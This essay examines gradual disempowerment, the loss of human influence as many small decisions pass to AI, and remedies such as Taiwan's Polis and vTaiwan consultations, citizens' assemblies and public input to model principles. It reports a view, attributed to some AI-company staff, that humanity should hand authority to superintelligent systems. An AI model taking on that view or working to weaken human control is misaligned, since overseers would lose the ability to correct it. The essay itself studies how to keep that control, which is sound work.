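# Plurality, democratic input and coordination tools as remedies for the gradual handing of decisions to AI

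## Why many separate consents do not add up to collective consent

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small replacements of people by AI, without any seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the sudden takeovers that most writing on AI risk describes, and argues that it could happen without any AI plotting against people. A replacement typically begins as a handoff, a transfer of a decision or task from people to an AI system, and whoever makes the handoff usually agrees to it. For example, a bank might let a model score loan applications because it is cheaper, or a ministry might automate its benefit checks because it has a backlog.

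Collective consent to handing decisions to AI means that the people affected agree to the total effect of many handoffs, which is different from each person agreeing to their own. Several proposals aim to make collective consent possible: Plurality, a programme by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and the economist Glen Weyl; work on democratic input to AI by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research non-profit; and AI tools meant to help people judge what is true and reach agreements. Whether any of them could work depends on how people lose their influence.

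### Why institutions have needed people

People deliberately control some institutions by voting or by taking their business elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues call this explicit control, and they think it only partly explains why institutions serve people. They attribute the rest to implicit alignment, which arises because institutions cannot run without people. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army and police. It cannot treat all of them badly for long, since they can stop paying, stop working or refuse orders. Companies need employees in much the same way, and until recently only people could produce culture.

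Each time AI replaces human workers, the state needs its citizens' work a little less. A state that lives mainly on taxes on AI profits, rather than on its citizens' work, has little incentive to represent them. It would resemble rentier states, which draw their income from oil or minerals and often answer poorly to their populations. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a solid democracy, probably because its parliament and courts long predate the oil money. If so, institutions that people build before the revenue shifts may hold, while later ones may never get the power they need.

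Competition is part of the reason nobody would stop the gradual handing of decisions to AI. A manager who keeps people in jobs that AI does better loses ground to one who does not, and the same is true of ministries and whole countries. The usual remedies can also be undermined. Voters might use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that grow rich by replacing people can spend some of that money on lobbying and persuasion to win rules and attitudes that favour further replacement. Making every AI system do exactly what its owner wants would not be enough either, because the owners are under the same competitive pressure.

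Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, raised an empirical objection in an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, where he argued against what he calls the "silent consensus" that AI will inevitably come to run companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball pointed out that someone who heard a description of today's AI five or ten years ago would have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment than anyone now observes. He conceded that he could be wrong, particularly if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones. His point is a good argument against confident timetables but a weaker one against the mechanism, which allows people to keep their influence for as long as institutions still need them and to lose it late. That does make the theory hard to test early enough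 for the result to be useful.

### A handoff in the Netherlands

*Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Andrew Sorota's essay in *Noema*, describes an early case. The Dutch government used automated systems to track welfare benefits, with minimal human intervention. This led to false accusations of fraud against more than 20,000 families, and the affair helped bring about the resignation of the entire government in 2021.

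Sorota describes a general pattern in which officials with a backlog and a tight budget tend to adopt whatever looks objective and efficient. The algorithm's recommendation becomes the default and then the rule. A clerk is still involved but seldom overrides the software, partly because the institution discourages deviation and partly because the clerk has forgotten how. Sorota does not trace this pattern through the Dutch case, so the case is better evidence for the harm than for the steps leading to it. He thinks democracies are prone to the pattern because their citizens already live under a "paradigm of deference", in which they vote every few years and leave the daily decisions to officials and experts.

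The officials had authority to run a benefit system, but that did not mean the families had agreed to let software judge them. The correction came only after the damage, and through an old channel, a cabinet that had to answer for what it had done. It is fairly easy to hold someone to account for one failed system with thousands of identifiable victims, but much harder to do so for the combined effect of ten thousand systems that mostly work.

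### A game with 100 parties

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that 100 parties (firms, ministries, households) each decide whether to delegate to AI. Each time a party delegates, it gains 5, but all 100 parties, including the delegator, lose 0.1 each because institutions now depend slightly less on people.

If *k* other parties delegate, a party that also delegates gets 5 − 0.1(*k* + 1), and a party that abstains gets −0.1*k*. Each party therefore does better by 4.9 if it delegates, however many others do. But if all 100 delegate, each ends at 5 − 10 = −5, which is worse than the 0 each would have if none did.

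| Parties that delegate | Each delegator gets | Each abstainer gets | Sum over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.9 | −0.1 | −5 |
| 25 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −125 |
| 50 | 0 | −5 | −250 |
| 75 | −2.5 | −7.5 | −375 |
| 100 | −5 | – | −500 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Every party consents to its own handoff, but nobody has chosen the outcome in the last row. The early results are also misleading, because delegators are better off than before until half of the parties have joined. Yet the total falls by 5 with every handoff, including the first, because the party that delegates gains 4.9 while the other 99 lose 9.9 between them. Once everyone has delegated, no party can improve its position by withdrawing alone, because taking its decisions back would move it from −5 to −9.9.

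The bad outcome depends on the size of the loss that each handoff imposes on every party. If that loss is 0.04 instead of 0.1, each party still does better by delegating, now by 4.96, but when all 100 do so, each finishes at 1, ahead of where it started. The game therefore does not prove that handoffs do harm on balance. An AI system that finds a new drug benefits many people besides its owner, and a fuller model would have to count that. More important for the question of consent, the parties make the same choices whether the outcome is good or bad, so a hundred freely given agreements do not show whether anyone wants the combined result.

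Even if the parties talked it over and all promised to abstain, each would still gain 4.9 by breaking the promise. They would need a way to hold one another to it, such as a penalty larger than 4.9.

### What consent would require

Political philosophers have long asked what entitles some people to hold power over others. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, ask the same question about automated decision systems, the software that helps decide on loans, school places, job applications or bail.

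Public acceptance does not make power legitimate, because the public can be mistaken. Enron and Volkswagen both had good reputations until their misconduct came out. People also become less inclined to re-examine an institution as it becomes part of daily life, so acceptance of a widely used system is especially weak evidence of legitimacy. Competence does not make power legitimate either. Someone may be far better than a friend at managing money and still have no right to run the friend's accounts.

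Consent does better in principle, but it has to be informed and voluntary, meaning the person had a reasonable alternative. Consent to automated systems often meets neither condition. People often do not know when a system is evaluating them, and few could understand how it works if they did. A defendant cannot choose a court without the risk-assessment tool, and if every lender uses a scoring model, a borrower can avoid the models only by not borrowing. The poor have the fewest alternatives. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that individual consent can at best legitimate low-stakes systems. They also consider John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires a justification for power that no reasonable person would reject. They find it too abstract for most detailed choices, such as how to weigh wrongly detaining people against wrongly releasing them.

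They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, where the standard is equal influence over the decision. Citizens can act through representatives instead of voting on each model, provided that elections are free and fair, the winners' platforms bind them as mandates, voters have the information to assess those platforms, and people can contest decisions afterwards. Citizens also don't have to settle technical questions. A parliament that authorises insurance companies, for example, sets limits on premiums and lets insurers set each premium within them.

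Stone and Mittelstadt's theory concerns the relation between a decision-maker and the people subject to its decisions, but no one decides the sum of many separate handoffs to AI. They also hold that legitimate power needs no fresh authorisation unless it changes hands or changes in kind. It seems reasonable to apply that test to the total, even though a defender of the present course could argue that there is nothing left to authorise because every handoff falls within rights that some firm or agency already has. A legislature that allowed firms to hire and fire, for example, did not thereby approve an economy with little hiring in it.

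The four conditions below are a test for collective consent. They combine Stone and Mittelstadt's standards with the arithmetic of the game, but Stone and Mittelstadt do not give this list themselves.

1. People have a say on the total effect. Equal influence over each handoff taken singly would leave the last row of the table untouched.
2. They have information about that effect. Consent requires it, and so does an election that is supposed to give a mandate.
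3. They can bind those who deploy AI. Otherwise each party still gains by going its own way.
4. They can later reverse the decision. A lone party cannot afford to, and an authorisation that nobody can withdraw would amount to the permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Personal consent is voluntary because people have a reasonable alternative. Collective consent lacks this safeguard, since outvoted people have to live with the result, so equal influence has to take its place. Collective consent in this sense is closer to authorising a government than to signing a contract. It also comes in degrees. No process is perfectly democratic, but Stone and Mittelstadt argue that an imperfect one can still confer some legitimacy. The power to bind those in charge is harder to do without. A process that lacks it may show accurately what people want, but those in charge can ignore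 the results.

### Wide use and wide unease

Americans are adopting AI while objecting to how fast it is developing. The share of US adults who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, and the share who never use it at work fell from 58% to 45%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) found that by 2026 roughly one adult in four used a chatbot daily. Yet 64% of the 2,140 adults polled in September 2026 said that AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8% said too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow's (2026) report for the AP-NORC Center. The share who said "too quickly" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Eight in ten of all respondents wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

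Many people who use AI also worry about its pace. If 62% of adults use AI at least occasionally and 64% think it is moving too fast, then at least 26% must do both, assuming that use has not fallen since late 2025. Like a party in the game, these people can consistently delegate because it benefits them and still prefer a world in which fewer people did, so their use of a chatbot does not amount to consent to the total amount of delegation. The 64% figure does not show a considered refusal either, because the survey question was about speed, not about which handoffs people would forbid or what they would give up to forbid them. The ordinary route from opinion to law also looks weak here, since Labow reports that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusts either party over the other.

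### An appeal to democratic processes

In November 2026 the heads of AI companies began to argue publicly about handing over decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken up for human control. Anthropic answered that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

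Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and accused unnamed rivals of praising human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. Days later, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which offers a starting point for shared safety standards.

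So the rival executives agree, at least in public, that people should stay in charge. Amodei's phrase doesn't specify which processes he means or what they could forbid a company to do. He also distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The distinction is sensible for any one system, but gradual disempowerment happens through tasks. If AI takes over enough of them, people could be left with little control over their institutions, even if each task was unobjectionable and no one ever put an AI in government. Amodei accepts that deployment may have to slow where automation threatens severe job disruption, and someone would have to decide when that point had come.

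Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to strengthen human influence. They want democratic processes that are faster, more representative and harder to subvert. They also propose AI delegates, systems that speak, bargain or act on behalf of a particular person or group, so that people can keep up with competitors who use AI themselves. Appointing a delegate, however, is itself another handoff of decisions to AI. Finally, they recommend investing in forecasting and in tools for collective bargaining, which would let people see where the handoffs are leading and agree on what to do about it. They write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

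## Plurality: finding agreement across groups, and whether it binds governments

One answer to the gradual handing of decisions to AI is to build different technology. In their 2024 book *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang argue that AI aimed at full automation takes people out of decisions, centralises power and weakens the middle class. They also criticise the libertarian alternative, in which speculative cryptocurrencies and addictive social media erode the ties between people. In extracts that Kramer published in *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy*, they cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe free societies as living in a "narrow corridor" between social collapse and authoritarianism. Weyl and Tang think information technology is squeezing that corridor from both sides.

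Weyl and Tang think neither danger is inevitable, because both depend on what governments and investors choose to fund. American public money paid for the early internet, but they complain that democracies have since mostly tried to restrain new technology instead of building digital counterparts to the post office and the public library. Plurality is their name for technology that helps people cooperate across social differences. They argue that collaboration drives social progress and diversity fuels it, so they want tools that make use of disagreement without trying to make everyone think alike.

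Weyl and Tang think software can find agreement across groups by adapting the statistics behind social media feeds. A feed often predicts what each user will like from the choices of similar users, and so tends to show people more of what they already believe. The same kind of statistics can pick out statements that dissimilar users both accept. Ranking statements by their support among groups that usually disagree, rather than by total support, is called bridging. X, formerly Twitter, does this on a large scale in Community Notes, which adds user-written context to posts. Weyl and Tang concede that the evidence on whether feeds polarise people is mixed, but their case requires only that someone could choose a different ranking rule.

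### How Polis scores agreement

Polis, the tool at the centre of Taiwan's experiments, is an open-source website that maps the opinions of large groups. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, present it partly as a remedy for a weakness of elections: parties bundle many issues together, so voters have to give up some of their views to support others. In Polis, an organiser asks an open question and participants answer with short statements. Other participants see the statements one at a time and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants can't reply to statements, which limits trolling.

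The software arranges the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If a participant never saw a statement, it fills in the average vote on that statement. It drops participants with fewer than seven votes. Principal component analysis then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map that keeps as much of the variation in the votes as possible, so people who vote alike end up near one another. A clustering algorithm divides the participants into two to five groups, choosing the number that makes the groups most compact and best separated. The software uses only the votes and doesn't analyse what the statements mean.

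For each group *g* and statement *c*, Polis then estimates the chance that a member of the group agrees:

P(*g*, *c*) = (1 + number in *g* who agree) / (2 + number in *g* who voted)

The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate, so it is one half when there are no votes, and a single early vote cannot push it to 0 or 1. The bridging score, which Small and colleagues call group-aware consensus, is the product of the estimates for all the groups.

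Suppose that Polis has found one group of 80 people and another of 20, and that everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Total support | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 76 | 2 | 78% | 77/82 × 3/22 ≈ 0.13 |
| Y | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

X wins an ordinary vote, but Y has a much higher bridging score because seven in ten people in each group accept Y, while only one in ten of the smaller group accepts X. The score multiplies the groups' acceptance rates, so a very low rate in any group keeps it low even if acceptance is nearly unanimous elsewhere.

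The protection for minorities gives individual votes unequal weight. One more person agreeing with Y raises its score by about 0.032 if that person belongs to the small group but by only about 0.008 if they belong to the large one, so a minority member's vote counts nearly four times as much. This seems a sensible way to choose statements for further discussion, but using it to make law would need a separate defence, since democratic authorisation normally rests on equal influence. The groups also depend on who takes part, and a few hundred people who coordinated their votes could in principle form their own group and block any statement they disliked.

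### Ride-sharing in 2015

Taiwan first used Polis for national policy in 2015, to decide how to regulate Uber. It did so through vTaiwan, a consultation process built by g0v, a community of volunteer programmers and activists. According to Small and colleagues, the organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and other interested groups, and advertised on Facebook to reach men and women in different regions. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements. Moderators removed duplicates and unclear or irrelevant statements, and the software dropped people who had cast too few votes, which left 98 statements and 1,238 participants.

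The participants split into a group for Uber and a group against it. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), opponents outnumbered supporters by about two to one. As each side tried to win votes from the other, people began to write about things both could support, such as passenger safety and liability insurance. Agreement depended a good deal on wording. For example, opponents of Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but did not dispute that taxi service could improve.

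By the end, almost everyone approved of seven statements. One was that the government should set up a fair regulatory regime, which settles little because hardly anyone could oppose it. Others were more specific, such as that private passenger vehicles should be registered and that a driver should be free to work for several fleets. Tang took the statements into face-to-face talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government then adopted regulations along those lines.

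The process found terms that the most interested parties could accept, which is often what a deadlocked regulator needs. This is a good result, though not quite a popular mandate. Small and colleagues compare the turnout with that of an opinion poll, but a pollster selects the sample, whereas most of these participants chose to take part.

In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026), an anthropologist at Leiden University, doubts that "consensus" is the right word for what Polis finds. She argues that Polis replaces agreement reached through talk with a pattern found in votes, and that this pattern can create "illusions of consensus". Her example is a civic association near Amsterdam that tried Polis once and gave it up. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, could see no substantive connection between the statements the software grouped as points of agreement. Connor also draws on political scientists'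 complaint that engineers try to remove conflict and power struggles from democracy.

Taiwan's practice partly answers Connor's criticism, because the votes on Uber only set the agenda for people who then had to bargain face to face. Weyl and Tang also deny wanting to remove conflict. They argue that a map of opinion can help scattered people find allies, and that a new consensus will create opposition that cuts across the old camps. The criticism is stronger where organisers skip the talks and treat the map as the public's answer.

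### Deepfakes and fraud in 2024

Taiwan's deliberation on 23 March 2024 relied on discussion and random selection instead. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and got 1,760 valid replies. From these, the organisers chose people to match the population by sex, age and region, and 447 attended, in 44 online groups. They watched short videos, discussed policy options and put questions to experts. Tang has said that AI only facilitated, and that participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could go forward.

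Tang calls the method a "lottocracy" and elsewhere compares the participants to jurors. The comparison is fair for how they were selected, but fewer than 1% of the messages produced a valid reply, so people with an interest in the subject were probably over-represented. In addition, 12 of the 44 groups consisted of digital practitioners.

The participants considered how large platforms should use AI against false information, and whether to rely on self-regulation or the state. According to Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024), 436 people completed surveys before and after. About 85% favoured stronger self-regulation by platforms. About 89% wanted platforms to use new technology to identify AI-generated content, up 2.6 percentage points, so the great majority already held this view before the discussion. In the groups, people also called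 for heavy fines, certification of AI systems, citizen involvement in evaluating them, and the suspension of any system found to damage information integrity until it was reviewed and improved.

An anti-fraud law followed in July 2024. The bill barred online advertising platforms from carrying fraudulent advertisements and required clear disclosure when an advertisement used a deepfake of a person. Tang presents the assembly as Taiwan's response to scam advertisements and an alternative to top-down censorship. The ministry claimed less, writing only that the results "correspond to" a bill the cabinet had recently proposed. According to Yu (2024), in *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, the government and parliament had already shifted their priority towards fraud in 2022. The assembly may well have made the law easier to pass or lent it some legitimacy, but the evidence does not show that it caused the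 law. The ministry also mentions nothing in the bill that matches the demand to suspend harmful AI systems, which would have bound companies more than any other proposal.

The law also raised a question the assembly had not settled, which was how much power the government should have. Volunteers from vTaiwan held a meeting on the government's new powers in December 2024. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* quotes their coordinator, Peter Cui, as saying that legislators had usually sidelined human rights because the losses from fraud were so large. People can agree that platforms should detect deepfakes without agreeing to everything a government does in the name of stopping fraud.

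### What Tang proposed in 2026

Tang has since applied these ideas to AI itself. In October 2026 she discussed citizens' assemblies with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) starts from the limits of opinion polls, which show only broadly what rules people would accept. An assembly on the 2024 model would add information and argument before participants answered.

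Tang's November essay, *AI Referees Can Help* (2026), suggests that public AI referees could improve the quality of that argument by shifting online disputes from whose side someone is on to what is actually happening. Relying on such a referee would itself hand some judgment to AI, and doing so would be delicate because whoever controlled the referee would influence what many people believed. Its value would depend on whether people on opposing sides could inspect and replace it.

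"Reverse alignment" is the broadest of Tang's proposals and the one most closely related to gradual disempowerment. She explained it at an August event, transcribed on the public speech archive SayIt as *2026-08-29 Platform Originals* (2026). The idea is that institutions and AI systems should adapt to people, so that communities can still understand a system, question it, modify it, repair it and leave it. Tang wants people to experiment freely on a small scale when mistakes are reversible, much as early internet engineers did. She wants testing before release when mistakes are irreversible, as with biological or cyber weapons.

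Once a system is running, Tang wants a public record of which version is in use, who authorised it, whom it affects and where people can appeal. Developers would have to repair faults within a set time. If the public's comments changed the written principles on which a company trains its model, the company would also have to show that it had used the amended principles in the next round of training. She compares this to traffic law, under which pedestrians keep their right of way even as cars get faster.

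In a September interview (SayIt, *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, 2026), Tang added that society's capacity to check AI is falling behind what AI can do. She wants people to decide what a system is for before they build it, since an AI that only folds proteins is much easier to check than one that can do anything and chooses its own tasks. She sees no need to slow everything down, and would speed up translation tools, for instance, and redirect computing power meant for poorly understood systems to areas known to be safe.

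These proposals fit the conditions for collective consent better than Polis alone does, because they cover information and reversal as well as voice. They are less clear about who would compel companies to comply. Someone has to require the tests, enforce the repair deadline and punish a company that keeps no record, and that would ordinarily be a government.

### Advice that governments can ignore

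Jason Hsu, a former activist who helped create vTaiwan and later became an opposition legislator, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government did not have to heed it. One of its early successes shows what he meant. In March 2016, about 450 people used vTaiwan to break a four-year deadlock over online alcohol sales. They proposed limiting sales to a few platforms, accepting only credit cards and having buyers collect their orders from convenience stores, where staff could keep alcohol from children. By late April the government had a draft bill in parliament, but a new administration took office that year and withdrew all pending bills. MIT Technology Review found that this one never returned to parliament.

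The case also affects how to read vTaiwan's best-known statistic. According to Kramer's extracts from the book, vTaiwan deliberated on 28 issues, and 80% of them led to legislative action. vTaiwan's website made a similar claim in 2018, for 26 cases, but its wording was "decisive government action". Either phrase could cover a bill that parliament never passed, so the figure is not a count of laws. It does suggest that officials took the process seriously in those years. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, notes that staff from the responsible agencies had to take part, although this did not oblige them to agree.

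Officials later lost interest. In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, Noveck cites Hsu's statement that vTaiwan had played no part in a major decision since 2018 and that legislators did not take it seriously. Noveck, who directs a research centre on public participation and had praised the project, points out that other projects have had similar trouble. Residents of Madrid submitted 28,000 proposals to the city's online platform, and one became policy. vTaiwan now has five to seven active volunteers, around 50 participants at a typical event and no direct government support. However, People Powered report that Taiwan's human rights commission took up some of vTaiwan's comments on a draft AI law. The volunteers say they have no figures for how many policies they have shaped.

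C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, warned in 2018 that if governments ignored the recommendations, the process could become "openwashing", a pretence of transparency. He also wanted the government to try it on pensions and labour law, where more people had a stake. The administration used it only for digital economy issues, one at a time. None of these issues came close to the question of how much of a country's work and government people wanted to hand to machines.

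There is a reasonable case for leaving such processes advisory, because Taiwan has an elected parliament and 1,238 volunteers on a website have no right to overrule it. Tang's remedy was to bring the method into government. Join, an official petition platform she oversaw, had nearly five million users by 2018, in a country of 23 million. Agencies that agreed to take part had to answer any petition with more than 5,000 signatures point by point, explaining what they accepted or rejected. Tang described it as the same process with career civil servants in place of volunteers, and said that senior officials needed some "hand-holding" before they saw online commenters as people with expertise rather than a mob.

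A duty to give reasons is worth having because it makes a refusal public, and opponents can use that refusal at the next election. But the government still makes the decision, so the duty works only as long as the government has something to fear from ignoring the public. vTaiwan began at a time when the government had such a fear. In 2014, students and activists of the Sunflower Movement occupied government buildings for more than three weeks and stopped a trade agreement with China. The government invited them to build a platform only after that. The software organised what citizens wanted to say, but the pressure to listen came from the protest. If states come to need their citizens less, that pressure is likely to weaken, and better information about public opinion will not replace it.

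### Keeping the vote and losing the power

A more radical objection is that binding a government might not be enough, because the government may no longer make the decisions. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (March 2026), Sahoo imagines a state in which people still vote and representatives still approve budgets, but mostly ratify AI recommendations they cannot understand.

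In Sahoo's account, AI-run media keep drawing attention to whatever crisis is most vivid. Officials under pressure to react quickly come to see human deliberation as a delay and delegate more. Experts in slow, preventive work leave or move to emergency work, and the institution loses the ability to judge the advice it gets. Meanwhile, the AI systems keep acting on the values that people held when they built them. Sahoo argues that formal complaint channels could even make matters worse through "legitimacy laundering": people see that their objections have been recorded, do not notice how rarely objections succeed, and accept further delegation.

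Sahoo's model tracks an institution's capacity to challenge AI recommendations. Each year the capacity shrinks by 8% multiplied by the share of decisions delegated, and by a further 9% if people do not use it. An institution that delegates every decision and does not use this capacity therefore loses 17% of it a year, and more than half within four years. In his simulations, human capacity becomes too low to recover after about 18 years. Appeals registers and similar safeguards delay that to about 25 years but do not prevent it.

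The simulation is weak evidence that this will happen. Sahoo takes his rates from research on outsourcing and the loss of skills, and nobody knows whether they apply to governments that use advanced AI. More seriously, the equation has no term for rebuilding capacity, so capacity can only stay level or fall, and any delegation makes it fall by assumption. Taiwan's experience doesn't confirm the theory either. vTaiwan faded because ministers and legislators lost interest, with no AI involved.

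The argument about complaints does not depend on the simulation, and it applies directly to Tang's appeals and version records. In another transcript on SayIt, a questioner raised much the same worry, asking how to stop power from staying at the top while responsibility is spread among models, vendors and committees until nobody is accountable. Tang insists on naming who authorised each version, which partly answers this worry because it gives people someone to hold responsible. The answer would be more convincing if the record also had to show how many appeals succeeded. The right to leave helps less, because people can stop using a chatbot but cannot stop dealing with the tax office.

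Sahoo wants public forums in different regions and generations to keep debating collective values, with AI supplying information. He would require people to deliberate on high-impact decisions even when a machine could decide faster. He also adds constitutional protections to the Plurality programme: budgets that a government cannot take money from in a crisis, and limits on what it may delegate. These would have to be in place before officials lost the ability, or the wish, to create them.

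The philosopher Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. It could consider the total effect of AI, which Taiwan's processes never did, and no new administration could shelve its work by withdrawing a bill. But in Taiwan, ministries and parliament turned proposals into rules. When the ministry put the 2024 participants' concerns to international technology companies, the companies expressed a positive attitude to letting a Taiwanese centre evaluate their language models. Landemore's assembly would have no state to make its proposals binding, so it would have to rely on the same goodwill from companies.

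## Democratic input to AI: what the public is asked, and what it can decide

Democratic input means structured processes in which members of the public help decide how AI systems should behave or be tested. Companies may be more willing to listen to the public if its opinions come in a form they can use. This is roughly the strategy of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works in this field and brings public opinion to AI developers as data and tests.

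The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) argues for democratic input because a few companies choose the default behavior of models used worldwide, so their private choices become global rules. It adds that regulators are slower than the technology and that experts cannot settle questions of value on everyone's behalf. CIP therefore wants a repeating cycle of asking people what they want from AI, looking for norms that different groups share, turning those norms into tests, and offering the tests to companies and governments. The cycle starts again once the models have changed.

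### Two experiments in 2023

CIP and Anthropic first tried to put public opinion into a model in 2023. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. For an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population, used Polis to submit 1,127 proposed principles and cast about 38,000 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates, kept the proposals that had support across the opinion groups, and rewrote them as instructions. They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own.

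The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, though the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions measured, and did as well on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer. So a company can train a model on the public's principles without an obvious loss of quality. Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution for its products, but when it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights.

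OpenAI paid ten outside teams to run their own experiments. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes one that the think tank Chatham House ran with vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. It involved 528 people in an international group, 327 in a youth group and 212 in Taiwan. People agreed easily about priorities, and 307 of 389 statements had the support of at least 70% of voters. The team then asked how AI should handle subjects where human rights conflict with local law or culture. In Taiwan 43 of 75 statements reached that level of support, but in the youth group only 2 of 51 did.

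The votes on individual statements show why. Participants voted 195 to 74 against ChatGPT following a country's laws if that country does not respect human rights, but they also voted 144 to 106 in favour of AI tools reflecting religious traditions in very religious countries. A company that wanted to follow both votes would still have to decide what to do when a religious tradition conflicts with human rights.

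About half of the international group lived in the UK and about half worked in or around AI, so it did not represent the world's population. Devine and colleagues had wanted a range of interested voices, not a representative sample. They were more concerned that nobody had to make a decision at the end of the process. Taiwan's parliament had usually filled that role for vTaiwan. They sent the results to OpenAI and urged that future exercises connect deliberation to decision-making power.

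### How OpenAI used public input

In 2025 OpenAI used public input to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the Spec matches people's views, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it read the Spec.

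Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. The reviewers had a fair reason not to follow the majority automatically, because someone judging a single answer has no reason to consider what would happen if a model wrote targeted political messages for millions of people. But this could equally mean that OpenAI should have asked people about those wider effects. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and it concedes that a heavily automated process may not be legitimate enough. It also warns that public input is less likely to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules.

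It is unclear whether the public had any part in the October 2026 version of the Model Spec. In March, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said the company was investing in methods such as collective alignment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI made the October revision because its models are becoming more intelligent and now take consequential actions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This arrangement gives the public as a body no role, though changes that the public prompted in 2025 may survive in the new text.

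### A thousand people every other month

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues programme tries to make consultation routine. According to the project's *Global Dialogues*, participants come from Prolific, an online panel for research studies, and spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a platform for discussions among large groups. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which reports on a peacebuilding project, explains that a moderator asks a question, participants write answers, and they then vote on other people's answers, both by agreeing or disagreeing and by choosing between pairs. The United Nations has used Remesh for more than 60 dialogues, including some in Yemen and Iraq.

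*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) explains that because nobody can read a thousand answers in an hour, Remesh uses a language model to infer how people would have voted on answers they never saw, and adds those inferred votes to the real ones. The reported support for a written answer is therefore partly an AI prediction of what people think. CIP looks for answers supported across groups as well as for minority concerns.

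CIP says that in 2025 it ran six dialogues with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries. That number of participants looks too high, because *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026), co-written by Hadfield of CIP, lists seven rounds with about 7,500 participants in total. The larger figure may include people from CIP's other projects.

Hadfield and Konya also measure how closely the participants resemble the world. If *p*ᵢ is a group's share of the sample and *q*ᵢ its share of the world's population, then

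GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

If 80% of a sample lived in cities and 60% of the population did, the index would be 1 − ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.8, meaning a fifth of the sample would be in the wrong category. Global Dialogues averages 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent and 0.60 for country. For combinations of country, gender and age, it averages 0.34, whereas a perfectly chosen sample of 1,000 could reach about 0.79.

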